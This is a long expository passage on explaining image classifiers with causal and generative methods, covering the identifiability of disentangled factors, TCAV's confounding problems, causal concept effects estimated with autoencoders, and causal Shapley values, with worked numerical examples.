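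The published digit sweeps mostly kept thickness and slant constant, so something besides these formulas must have favoured that solution. Rolínek and colleagues found a likely reason in the encoder. For each image, a typical encoder returns a separate bell curve for every coordinate, so the decoder receives a code with independent noise in each one. The reconstruction is most accurate if the encoder allows more noise in coordinates that hardly affect the image and less in those that affect it a lot. This works best when different coordinates change the image in perpendicular directions, so training favours such decoders. Rolínek and colleagues include "by accident" in their title because they assume that the encoder was given this form for convenience.

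The mathematics is simple for a linear decoder with directions W and noise variance σ². *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) gives the covariance of the ideal encoder as

(I + WᵀW/σ²)⁻¹

An encoder without correlations can match this only if the matrix is diagonal, which means the columns of W are perpendicular. The best decoder is then unique, except for the order and signs of its factors.

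However, the classifier may not use perpendicular directions. In the example with two correlated inputs, the perpendicular directions that match the data are the diagonals, about (0.97, 0.97) and (0.22, −0.22). If α were on the longer diagonal, sweeping it would change x1 and x2 equally. Preferring perpendicular directions makes the result of training more predictable, but in this case it would make the explanation slightly worse.

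### The impossibility theorem

Changing the prior to something other than a bell curve does not remove the ambiguity. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general result about disentanglement, the attempt to learn a code in which each coordinate stands for one real factor of the data. Suppose that d factors, with d greater than 1, are independent and have the joint density p(z) = Π p(z_i). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f from the possible values of z to themselves such that

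- f(z) has the same distribution as z, and
- every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z, almost everywhere.

A decoder that first undoes f would produce the same images from the scrambled factors f(z). Unsupervised training uses only the images, so it cannot determine which set of factors is the real one. The theorem covers distributions that rotation would change, such as uniform ones.

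Locatello and colleagues say that learning the right factors may still be possible in practice if the data have some special structure and the training method happens to favour it. But we cannot confirm from the images alone that the method and the data match in this way.

"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" reports an experiment with more than 12,000 autoencoders, trained on seven image collections whose true factors were known. The experiment used six training objectives, each at six strengths, with 50 random starting points per strength. Each autoencoder was scored on how well its learned coordinates separated the true factors. The choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average, and the objective and its strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random starting point, which often had enough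 effect for a run with poor settings to score higher than a run with good ones.

Without the true factors, they found no reliable way to identify the good runs, even using scores such as reconstruction error. When they applied settings that had worked well on one dataset to another, the resulting model was at least as good as a randomly chosen one only 59.3% of the time, even with the same measure of success.

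These experiments did not include the method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, which uses the classifier's outputs as extra information and does not try to match each coordinate to one real factor. The theorem therefore does not refute the method. But anyone who looks at a sweep and says "this factor is the sleeve length" assumes the kind of match that the theorem rules out without further assumptions. Training the explainer several times from different starting points would be a sensible precaution, although the runs could also agree because they share a bias.

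Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) are more optimistic. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, they define a factor as something that changes the image in a direction perpendicular to the changes made by every other factor. They prove that, under this definition and some technical conditions, images alone are enough to identify independent factors, up to their order and scale, if at most one factor follows a bell curve. Perpendicular effects are an assumption of the kind that Locatello and colleagues said was necessary, although the paper presents its proof as a challenge to their impossibility result. The standard prior of an autoencoder does not meet the bell curve condition, because every factor in it follows one. Even when the conditions hold, the result would identify factors of the images, which the classifier may not use.

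### What makes factors identifiable?

One remedy is to label some images with the true values of the factors. However, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning*, prove that methods with an independent prior fail to separate causally related factors even with labels. This is because, as in the two-input example, independent coordinates cannot equal correlated factors. Their method replaces the independent prior with a structural causal model. It requires at least the order in which the factors can cause one another, but it remained competitive with only about 100 labelled images.

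Another remedy is to collect pairs of images that share some factors, such as two photographs of the same object under different lighting. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) cites a later result by Locatello and others that such pairs can identify the factors, up to a change of scale in each factor. Unlike single images, the pairs provide evidence of which properties can vary while others stay the same.

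Interventions on the real factors can also provide this evidence. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) allows the factors to cause one another and the images to depend on them in almost any smooth, reversible way. It proves that two different interventions on each factor are enough to identify the causal graph and the factors, up to the factors' order and scale. Each intervention must cut the factor off from its usual causes. The researcher has to know which two datasets come from interventions on the same factor, but not which factor it is. The proof uses the fact that the two datasets in a pair differ only in how one factor was set, so the ratio of their probabilities at any image depends on that factor alone. A learned coordinate that reproduces this ratio cannot have other factors mixed into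 it.

If each intervention affects a single factor, the number of interventions has to grow with the number of factors. For linear models, *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that one per factor is enough and, in the worst case, necessary. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, show that far fewer are needed if each can affect several factors at once. Their theorem concerns d factors Z and a longer list of measurements X, with

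Z = AᵀZ + ν and X = BZ

The matrix A gives the strength of each causal link between factors, and the links form no loops. The noise terms ν are independent, and the columns of the decoder B are linearly independent. In each environment, someone holds an unknown set of factors constant. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- One environment has no interventions. For every pair of factors, some environment intervenes on the first but not the second, and another intervenes on the second but not the first.
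- The data cover two noise settings, and in the environment without interventions, the ratio of the noise variances between the two settings is different for every factor.

The distributions of X then determine the causal graph, the factors, the decoder and the set of factors held constant in each environment, all up to a relabelling of the factors. The factors and the decoder are also determined only up to scale. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d. Five interventional environments can meet the condition on pairs for ten factors, and nine can meet it for a hundred.

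Lee and colleagues have in mind experiments such as switching off several genes at once. Photographs are a harder case because they do not depend linearly on the factors of a scene, and because somebody would have to carry out the interventions by repainting the objects in the workshop and photographing them again. Changing α in a trained decoder does not count, since one could make such changes equally well in a decoder with rotated factors. Welch, Zhang and Uhler (2024) note in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Purely Observational Data* that assuming direct interventions on hidden factors is itself debatable, because a factor that somebody can set directly is arguably no longer hidden.

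The guarantees are weaker when the evidence is weaker. Welch and colleagues use a single dataset without interventions, and assume a linear decoder and nonlinear causal links with Gaussian noise. They can recover each factor only as a mixture with others at the same level of the causal graph or further upstream, and they prove no method can do better under these assumptions. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) allows much more general differences between environments, and recovers each factor mixed with some of its direct causes. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) relaxes several of the usual conditions on interventions, and separates groups of factors instead of individual ones. A guarantee for groups might be enough for an explainer that only needs to separate α from β, but none of these theorems involves a classifier.

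### Binary concepts

The simplest way to get more readable factors is to restrict what a factor may do. Tran, Akimoto and colleagues (2021) did this in *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* after finding that the earlier method produced confusing factors for a classifier of the handwritten letters A to F. Using that method, they trained an explainer with ten factors, three of them causal, and examined the factor with the largest effect. Lowering it turned one D into a B and another D into a C. Raising it added a middle stroke to some letters but also reshaped their right side. The factor clearly affected the output, but it did not correspond to any one part of a letter.

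Their own explainer represents each concept by a switch γ, which is 0 or 1, and a number α that sets the concept's form. The decoder receives the product γ × α, so turning the switch off removes both the concept and its form. For example, one switch might control whether a letter has a bottom stroke, while its α sets the stroke's length. Further factors β control properties of the whole letter, such as slant. The causal term rewards only the effect of the switches, so α and β should change the picture without changing the label.

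When measuring the effect of the causal factors, Tran and colleagues also dropped the assumption that these factors are independent. An E has both a middle and a bottom stroke, so the two tend to occur together. During training, the method repeatedly estimates how often each combination of switches occurs in the data and uses these frequencies to compute the mutual information. Allowing switches to be correlated avoids the difficulty in the two-input example, because two concepts that usually occur together can still have separate switches. The method is not designed to learn whether one concept causes another.

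Users can then add rules about what makes a concept easy to understand. For greyscale images, Tran and colleagues used the rules that a switch should change only a few pixels and that turning it on should only add ink. Without such rules, one switch for a classifier of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 replaced every 4, 7 and 9 with a 1. This had a large effect but did not explain why the classifier recognised a 1. With the rules, the method found a top stroke that distinguishes a 7 from a 1.

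It found three concepts for the six letters, and Tran and colleagues identified them as the bottom, middle and right strokes. The resulting explanation of an E is easy to read. Without the bottom stroke the classifier would call it an F, without the middle stroke a C, and with a right stroke a B.

Tran and colleagues measured the effect of the switches on real images by encoding each image, setting one switch and recording how often the label changed from each class to each other class. They called the sum of these proportions the "total transition effect". (The printed formula also seems to count images that keep their label, but the sum presumably leaves them out, since including them would make the total the same for every model.) In ten runs on digits, the independent prior sometimes gave high mutual information but a small transition effect. The two measures agreed better when the method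 used the estimated frequencies. Without the causal term, the method failed to find concepts that changed the output.

The comparison with the method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues was visual and used one trained model of each kind, so it does not establish how often either method gives clear factors. The rules also limit what the newer method can discover. If a classifier relied on the slant of a letter, changing the slant would move most of the ink, removing it in some places and adding it in others. A switch for slant would break both rules, and the method would tend to miss it or return a stroke instead. The rules reflect what the user expects an explanation to look like, and a classifier may not work that way.

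People still name the concepts by looking at the pictures. Tran and colleagues called one concept "bottom stroke" because the changed pixels looked like one, but they did not compare it with images with labelled strokes.

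## How is the effect of a named concept measured?

Tran and colleagues used their method to find concepts, then named them by looking at the images. Goyal and colleagues start with a named concept, such as "car" or "blonde hair", and images labeled by whether they show it. Their method then estimates how much the concept's presence changes the classifier's output.

Their main example is a classifier that recognises bicycles. In its training images, the presence of a car has a correlation of 0.8 with the presence of a bicycle, but the images are varied enough for the classifier to learn to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. Editing the cars out of the pictures would leave its output almost unchanged, yet many explanation methods would give "car" as a reason for the answer "bicycle". A harder case is the effect of the concept "male" on a classifier that recognises doctors. The ideal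 experiment would replace each male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes and position.

### The causal concept effect

The structural causal model has two lines:

- (C₀, C₁, …, C_k) = h(ε_C)
- I = g(C₀, C₁, …, C_k, ε_I)

Each concept C is 0 or 1, I is the image, and the two ε terms are independent noise. The function h decides which concepts occur together, so the correlation between cars and bicycles comes from h. The function g turns the concepts into an image. The intervention do(C₀ = a) runs h as usual and then overwrites C₀ with a before g produces the image. The causal concept effect (CaCE) of C₀ on the classifier f is

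CaCE(C₀, f) = E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)]

Statisticians call this quantity the average treatment effect, with the concept as the treatment.

In the model, one concept can change while all the others stay fixed. This assumption fails when concepts exclude each other. For example, a day scene that becomes a night scene is no longer a day scene. The model also leaves out any effect that one concept has on another.

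The result depends on both g and the classifier. If g is the natural process that produces street scenes, adding a car also adds its shadow and hides part of the road. If g pastes a fixed picture of a car onto a photograph, the same classifier may respond differently. Because CaCE is an average, it is 0 for colour in the "exclusive or" example, although colour matters there. Information flow has the same limitation.

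### The conditional difference and TCAV

Goyal and colleagues compare their estimates with two measures that rely on correlation. The first is the same formula without the do-operator:

E[f(I) | C₀ = 1] − E[f(I) | C₀ = 0]

This is the calculation that gave 0.8 for the colour of the red and green objects.

The second is TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It needs access to the network's activations, the numbers that a layer computes on the way to the output. To measure how much stripes matter for the class "zebra", a user takes these steps:

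1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. About 30 examples of a concept can be enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector v.
4. For each picture of a zebra, calculate whether a small step along v at that layer would raise or lower the score for "zebra". This is the directional derivative ∇h · v, where h is the part of the network between the layer and the score.
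5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which the derivative is positive.

A random set of pictures also produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. TCAV's neutral score is therefore 0.5, whereas CaCE's is 0. TCAV also uses only the sign of the derivative, so a concept that raises every picture's class score very slightly gets the maximum TCAV score of 1.

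Confounding arises at step 3. Suppose the classifier of red and green objects is a network that has discarded colour by the chosen layer, so that the activations record only shape. Since 90% of the red objects are round, the best boundary between red and green examples is the boundary between round and square. The vector for "red" then points towards "round", and a step along it raises the output for every picture. TCAV gives red a score of 1, although the network does not use colour. Repeating the procedure with new random pictures would not reveal the mistake, because the vector would point the same way each time.

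Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how much of a concept vector comes from context. They trained linear classifiers for 148 kinds of object on the activations of a ResNet50 network. For "horse", they then trained a second classifier using only pictures without horses, to separate those the first classifier had mislabelled as horses from the rest. Averaged over all the objects, the second classifiers detected the actual concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first classifiers and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which are often found in the same room, was 0.44.

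*Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (2020) proposes removing the effect of confounding from the concept labels before fitting the vector. It keeps the rest of TCAV unchanged, so the correction can only be as good as the adjusted labels.

### Two estimates from one autoencoder

To approximate g, Goyal and colleagues train a conditional variational autoencoder on the classifier's training data. The encoder receives an image, its class label and its concept label. The decoder receives a latent code and both labels, and produces an image. Because the concept label is a separate input, a user can change the concept without searching for a latent factor that controls it.

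The first estimate, Dec-CaCE, uses only the decoder. It decodes a random code twice with the same class label, once with the concept label set to 1 and once with it set to 0. The estimate is the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two pictures, averaged over many random codes.

The second, EncDec-CaCE, starts from a real image. The encoder infers a code for the image, and the decoder redraws it from that code with the concept label flipped. The estimate compares the classifier's outputs for the real and redrawn images, and averages over images. This method can estimate the concept's effect for a single photograph or for a chosen set, such as the images that the classifier gets wrong.

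### Coloured bars

The pictures of horizontal and vertical bars allow an exact check, because the experimenters can recolour each test bar without changing anything else. When red and green were equally common in both classes, the true effect of colour was 0, and TCAV also indicated that colour did not matter. When 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red, the true effect was still 0, but TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0. The table shows four further splits.

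| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect | Decoder estimate | Encoder estimate | Conditional difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The decoder estimate is within 0.05 of the true effect in every row. The encoder estimate is right in the first row and about half the true effect in the last two. In the second row it is 0.04, so a user would conclude that the network hardly uses colour.

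The conditional difference mostly measures how strongly colour and orientation are correlated in the data. For a classifier that always got the orientation right, it would be 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 in the first row and 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in the last, whether or not the classifier used colour. The measured values are 0.21 and 1.00. The TCAV column is on a different scale, where the neutral value is 0.5 rather than 0. Its score of 0.76 is well above neutral, even though colour has no effect on that network.

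### Digits, rooms and faces

The second dataset is a coloured version of the MNIST digits. Each digit has its own typical colour, and a parameter σ controls how much the colour of each image varies from it. The dataset has ten classes and 13 colours, and Goyal and colleagues measure the effect as the average absolute change in the ten class probabilities. The largest possible value is 0.2, because at most two of the ten probabilities can change by 1. As σ rose from 0.02 to 0.05, the true effect fell from 0.094 to 0.058, and the conditional difference fell from 0.154 to 0.118. Both estimates stayed within 0.005 of the true effect at all seven settings. TCAV gave nearly the same figures as the conditional difference, though Goyal and colleagues do not explain how they converted TCAV scores to this scale.

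The effect depended on the classifier. A large network relied more on colour than a small one with two convolutional layers, although both were trained on the same images. A better generator also made the estimates more accurate. An autoencoder with convolutional layers gave estimates 8% to 49% closer to the true effect than one without them.

For the third dataset, COCO-Miniplaces, the experimenters pasted an object cut from one photograph, such as a dog, into photographs of bathrooms and showers. They chose these two classes because networks easily confuse them. When the classes were easier to tell apart, the classifier learned to ignore the object and the true effect was 0. The object always had the same size and position, so the results show the effect of one cut-out in one place and are weaker evidence of how a dog in a bathroom would generally affect the output.

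The fourth dataset, CelebA, consists of photographs of celebrities labelled for attributes such as glasses and hair colour. The classifier sorts faces into male and female, and the concept is blonde hair. The photographs can't be retaken with different hair colours, so the reference value comes from StarGAN, an image generator that edits attributes of existing photographs.

In the table, a split of 99/1 means that the concept appears in 99% of bathrooms and 1% of showers, or in 99% of women and 1% of men.

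| Images | Split | Reference effect | Decoder estimate | Encoder estimate | Conditional difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 60/40 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 95/5 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Rooms | 99/1 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 99/50 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Faces | 60/40 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
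| Faces | 95/5 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Faces | 99/1 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Faces | 99/50 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

For rooms, the decoder estimate is again close to the truth, and the encoder estimate is again too low, by about half where the correlation is strong. For faces, the encoder estimate is more accurate than the decoder estimate and agrees almost perfectly with the reference.

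That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the StarGAN figure and the encoder estimate both come from editing a real photograph, running the classifier on both versions and subtracting one output from the other. If editing real photographs tends to understate an effect, as it did for bars and rooms, both numbers could be too low, and the decoder's 0.59 might be closer to the true effect. The paper reports no measurement that rules this out.

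StarGAN was a reasonable choice all the same. *AttGAN* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2017) compared several face editors, using a separate network to judge the edited attributes. StarGAN changed the requested attribute much more reliably than two earlier editors and disturbed the other attributes much less. But the paper also reports artefacts in StarGAN's images, and a classifier may respond to those.

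In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) used StarGAN to edit photographs and test a classifier trained to predict CelebA's label "attractive". Among women classified as unattractive, TCAV gave arched eyebrows a score of 0.995, the highest of any concept. Yet adding arched eyebrows to photographs of young women who lacked them changed the prediction to "attractive" for only 3.4%. Part of this gap arises because TCAV fully counts even a small push towards "attractive", while such a push rarely changes the predicted label. This does not explain why removing arched eyebrows from young women who had them changed the prediction to "attractive" more often, for 8.5%. For young men, the figures were 0.3% for adding and 21.4% for removing. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the TCAV score reflects concepts correlated with arched eyebrows.

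### When the generator learns the confounding

A decoder trained on confounded data can reproduce the confounding. Goyal and colleagues warn that their decoder might generate cars instead of the requested bicycles.

Suppose the decoder has learned the data perfectly. Over many random codes, the pictures it draws for class label l and concept label c are then distributed like the real images with those labels, so the classifier's average output for them is E[f(I) | C₀ = c, L = l]. Averaging over the class labels gives

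Dec-CaCE = Σ P(L = l) × ( E[f(I) | C₀ = 1, L = l] − E[f(I) | C₀ = 0, L = l] )

This is backdoor adjustment for the class label. It gives the true effect if, within each class, the concept is unrelated to everything else that affects the output. That condition was met in the bars, coloured digits and rooms datasets, where the colour or object was assigned at random within each class. The decoder estimate therefore had favourable conditions on all three datasets where the true effect was known.

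It is also unclear what the generator contributes, because anyone could compute the right-hand side of the formula from the labelled images and the classifier's outputs, without training an autoencoder. This adjusted difference would have been a stronger baseline than the plain conditional difference. It would be noisy for a 99/1 split, where few images show the rare combination, but the decoder has to learn from the same few images.

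If the decoder had no input for the class label, even the adjustment would be lost. A perfect decoder of the red and green objects that took colour as its only label would draw round objects for 90% of codes when the label was "red" and for 10% when it was "green". The estimated effect of colour would be 0.8, the same as the conditional difference, even though the classifier ignores colour.

In ordinary photographs, a concept is correlated with many things besides the class. Within the class "bicycle", pictures with cars probably show more tarmac and fewer forest paths. A decoder given only the labels "bicycle" and "car" will add tarmac along with the car, so the estimated effect of the car will include the effect of the tarmac.

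Generators can even exaggerate the correlations in their data. Nam, Mo and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking the Spurious Causality of Conditional Generation via Fairness Intervention*, trained a generator on CelebA with blondness as its only label. Men make up 5.72% of the blond people in the dataset but only 3.97% of those the generator produced. The share of people with glasses fell from 1.66% to 0.88%. On a coloured version of MNIST, 20% of the images in each class had the less common colour, but only 0.16% of the generated images did. Nam and colleagues point out that changing only the label in such a generator will change the other attribute as well. This experiment does intervene on the generator's input, but the relation it reveals does not hold between hair and sex in the world.

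An early face editor had the same fault. It computed the average difference between the codes of faces with and without blond hair, and added it to the code of a new face. In He and colleagues' examples, all three men became women when the editor changed their hair. If we used such an editor to explain a classifier of male and female faces, we would attribute the effect of changing the whole face to the hair. Goyal and colleagues' autoencoder is partly protected against this particular mistake, because sex is the class label and stays fixed.

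Bjøru and colleagues extend this protection by giving one generator many concept labels. If "young" is the only label, the generator may learn to add grey hair whenever it makes a face old. If "grey hair" is also a label, training penalises the generator for mixing up the two. But Bjøru and colleagues check the separation only by looking at the pictures, and they state that a generator learned from observations is not guaranteed to isolate a concept.

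More labels help only with the concepts somebody thought to label, and the labels may be unreliable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that CelebA's attribute labels are known to be inconsistent and partly inaccurate. If the annotators often labeled light brown hair as blonde, the measured effect of "blonde hair" is partly an effect of light brown hair.

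### Why is the encoder estimate too low?

Goyal and colleagues report that the decoder estimate did better on the bars but do not explain why. A likely reason is that the code of a real image already contains the concept. During training, the decoder always receives a code and a concept label from the same image. If the code of a red bar records its colour, the decoder can use that and rely little on the label. It first has to combine a "red" code with a "green" label when someone requests the counterfactual image. If it then keeps the old colour in half of the pictures, the estimate will be about half the true effect.

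De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023) observed this problem directly in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*. Their generators' output could fail to reflect a changed label when the code came from a real image, even when it reflected the label for random codes. This would explain why the decoder estimate, which uses random codes, is less affected.

Their results for handwritten digits also fit the explanation. They encoded real digits with an earlier type of autoencoder and changed the digit label. A separate classifier recognised the new digit in only 83% of the redrawn images. This rose to 98% when they tripled the weight of the penalty for storing unnecessary information in the code.

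As a further remedy, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues train auxiliary networks to recognise each attribute, then adjust the generator until these networks can recognise the changed attribute in the redrawn image. For brain scans with the patient's sex changed, this raised a recognition score from about 0.82 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, networks of this kind both guided the adjustment and measured its success, so part of the gain may come from the generator learning to fit them.

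The encoder estimate has a second source of error because it compares a real image with a decoded one. Suppose decoding alone raises the output by r, perhaps by blurring the picture. For an image with the concept, the estimate subtracts the output for the decoded picture, so it is r too low. For an image without the concept, it is r too high. These errors cancel on average if both kinds of image are equally common. With the 99/50 split, about three quarters of the bars are red, so an error of half of r would remain if the test images had the same split. This may be why the encoder estimate was worst in that case. However, r could also be negative, which would push the estimate up, and the encoder estimate was nearly right for rooms with the same split.

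Decoding both versions of the image easily avoids this second error. The method in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) encodes a real image, decodes it once with the original attributes and once with the changed ones, and runs the classifier on both decoded images. Any blur then affects both sides of the comparison.

### Two diagnostic tests

The true effect is usually unknown for photographs, so Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks on the autoencoder, both using a concept whose effect is known in advance.

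In the first, the concept is the class label itself. Changing a 3 into an 8 should greatly change the output of any good digit classifier, so a small estimate would mean that the autoencoder has not learned how the label affects the image. On the coloured digits, the average effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. Goyal and colleagues count this as a pass, although it is about a quarter below the maximum and they set no threshold beforehand.

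The second test adds a dummy concept to each image by coin toss. The concept has no relation to the digit, so its effect should be 0, but the estimate was 0.003. The decoder estimate on the coloured digits was too high by about the same amount, 0.002 to 0.003 at every setting. Small random differences between two decoded pictures could account for both errors, because absolute changes add up instead of cancelling.

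Goyal and colleagues say that failing a test suggests an estimate is substantially wrong, but passing does not show that it is right. The tests are too weak to distinguish a causal measure from a correlational one. The plain conditional difference would also be close to 0 for the dummy, because a coin toss is independent of everything in the image. For the class label, it would be close to its maximum if the classifier is accurate. The conditional difference would therefore pass both tests, even though it overestimated the effect of colour at every setting on the same dataset.

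A stricter control would be a concept that correlates with the class but that the classifier ignores, like the colour of the bars in the 60/40 split. There the conditional difference is 0.21 and the true effect is 0, so a measure that follows correlations would fail. The experimenters knew the true effect was 0 only because they could recolour the bars. Finding such a control for ordinary photographs would first require another way to establish what the classifier ignores.

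## What changes when the concepts cause one another?

The causal concept effect assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay fixed. This is reasonable for a car in a street scene but less so for age. Most people's hair turns grey as they get older, so anyone editing a photograph to make a face look older has to decide whether to change the hair too. Both edits are interventions, but they measure different effects.

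### Total and direct effects

Suppose a classifier gives photographs of faces a score for "old" and uses only the hair. The score is 0.9 for grey hair and 0.2 for any other colour. Half of the people are old. Grey hair occurs in 70% of the old people and 10% of the young ones. If age causes hair colour and nothing causes both, then

E[score | do(old)] = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

E[score | do(young)] = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27

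The difference of 0.42 is the total effect of age on the score, including effects through anything else that age changes. The direct effect is the change in the score when age changes but each person's hair stays the same. Here it is 0 because the classifier uses only hair.

The total effect is how much higher the classifier would score people if they were old, which matters to someone who suspects that it disadvantages older people. The direct effect shows whether the classifier responds to any sign of age other than hair, which matters to an engineer trying to fix it. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives a legal example of a question about a direct effect. In an employment-discrimination case, a US court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and everything else had been the same.

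The total effect depends on the population as well as the classifier. It equals (0.7 − 0.1) × (0.9 − 0.2), where the first factor describes the population and the second describes the classifier. If more old people dyed their hair, so that only 40% of old people were grey, the total effect would fall to 0.21 without any change to the classifier.

"Keeping the hair the same" can also mean two things. Write Y(x, z) for the output when someone sets the cause to x and the intermediate variable to z, and Z(x) for the value that the intermediate variable would take by itself under x. With x* as the starting value of the cause, Pearl defines

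- controlled direct effect: E[Y(x, z)] − E[Y(x*, z)]
- natural direct effect: E[Y(x, Z(x*))] − E[Y(x*, Z(x*))]

The controlled direct effect of age is measured with everyone's hair set to the same colour z, while the natural direct effect is measured with each person's hair set to the colour it would have been when they were young. Suppose a second classifier responds to wrinkles only on grey-haired faces, with scores of 0.9 for old and grey, 0.5 for young and grey, and 0.2 for everyone else. The controlled direct effect is 0.4 if everyone has grey hair and 0 if nobody does. The natural direct effect is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, since only 10% of people would be grey when young.

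The natural indirect effect is the effect of keeping everyone young but giving them the hair they would have had when old, and it equals 0.41 − 0.23 = 0.18. The total effect is 0.69 − 0.23 = 0.46, which is 0.24 more than the direct and indirect effects combined. The difference comes from people who gain wrinkles and grey hair together.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, bring total effects into Shapley values for tables of data. They define the value of a group S of known features as

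v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Janzing and colleagues started from the same expression but took the intervention to change only the values given to the program, which leads to the marginal average. Heskes and colleagues took the intervention to act on the world, so it also changes the features that S causes, but not the features that cause S.

They also split the contribution of each feature. Suppose feature i arrives after the features in S, and R stands for the features still to come. Then

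- direct part: E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(x_S)] − E[f(x_S, X_i, X_R) | do(x_S)]
- indirect part: E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(x_S, x_i)] − E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(x_S)]

The direct part is the change in the classifier's output when the value x_i is entered but the distribution of the later features stays the same. The indirect part is the further change when those features respond to x_i.

Suppose the first age classifier received age and hair colour as two columns and scored an old person with grey hair. The average score over everyone is 0.48. Adding age first raises the expected score to 0.69, and this gain of 0.21 is entirely indirect. Adding hair first raises it to 0.9, and age then adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, age gets a credit of 0.105, all indirect, and hair gets 0.315, all direct.

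*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keeps conditional averages but counts only the feature orders in which known causes come before their effects. Here age must come first, so the two features get equal credit.

| Version | Age | Hair |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0.42 |
| Causal | 0.105 | 0.315 |
| Asymmetric | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Each row adds up to the gap between 0.9 and 0.48, which equals the total effect of age only by coincidence.

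In a network that predicted income from census data, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one. Frye and colleagues attribute this to sex predicting later features such as marital status and occupation. However, Heskes and colleagues show that adding a causal arrow of zero strength can make asymmetric values jump. For an "exclusive or" of two independent inputs, each input gets a value of 1/4 when the output is 1. Adding a zero-strength arrow from the first input to the second changes the asymmetric values to 0 and 1/2, while the causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each.

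Heskes and colleagues used real data to train a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. from the date, season and weather. They placed the date before the season and the season before the weather in the causal order. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012, two days with temperatures of about 13°C and predictions of 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season. Causal values gave weight to both temperature and season, and explained the two days differently because the first was cool for October and the second was mild for December.

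Heskes and colleagues find the causal version more natural and cite psychological research in which people explain events by comparing them with what is normal. They did not test this on users. The marginal values still correctly show which columns the model mainly relied on, and someone debugging the model might prefer them.

### Abduction, action and prediction for images

Computing the total effect of a concept such as age on an image classifier requires a generator as well as a causal graph, because age is not a separate input that can be changed directly in a photograph. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) provides a general method that uses neural networks as the equations of a structural causal model and includes the image as one of its variables. This makes it possible to apply Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction to a photograph.

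Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, adapt these steps to StyleGAN2, an existing generator of realistic faces:

1. For abduction, they train a small network, the shift predictor, to turn an image's latent code into a code that fits a requested set of attributes. Training penalises codes that miss the request and codes that move far from the original.
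2. For action, they choose an attribute and set its new value.
3. For prediction, they shift the code, generate the new face and run the classifier on it.

They use the results to estimate two probabilities. Let a mean that the attribute is present and a′ that it is absent, and let y be the favourable output and y′ the unfavourable one:

- necessity = P(output would be y′ under do(a′) | a, y)
- sufficiency = P(output would be y under do(a) | a′, y′)

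Necessity is how often an image with both the attribute and the favourable output would lose that output if the attribute were removed. Sufficiency is how often an image with neither would gain the favourable output if the attribute were added.

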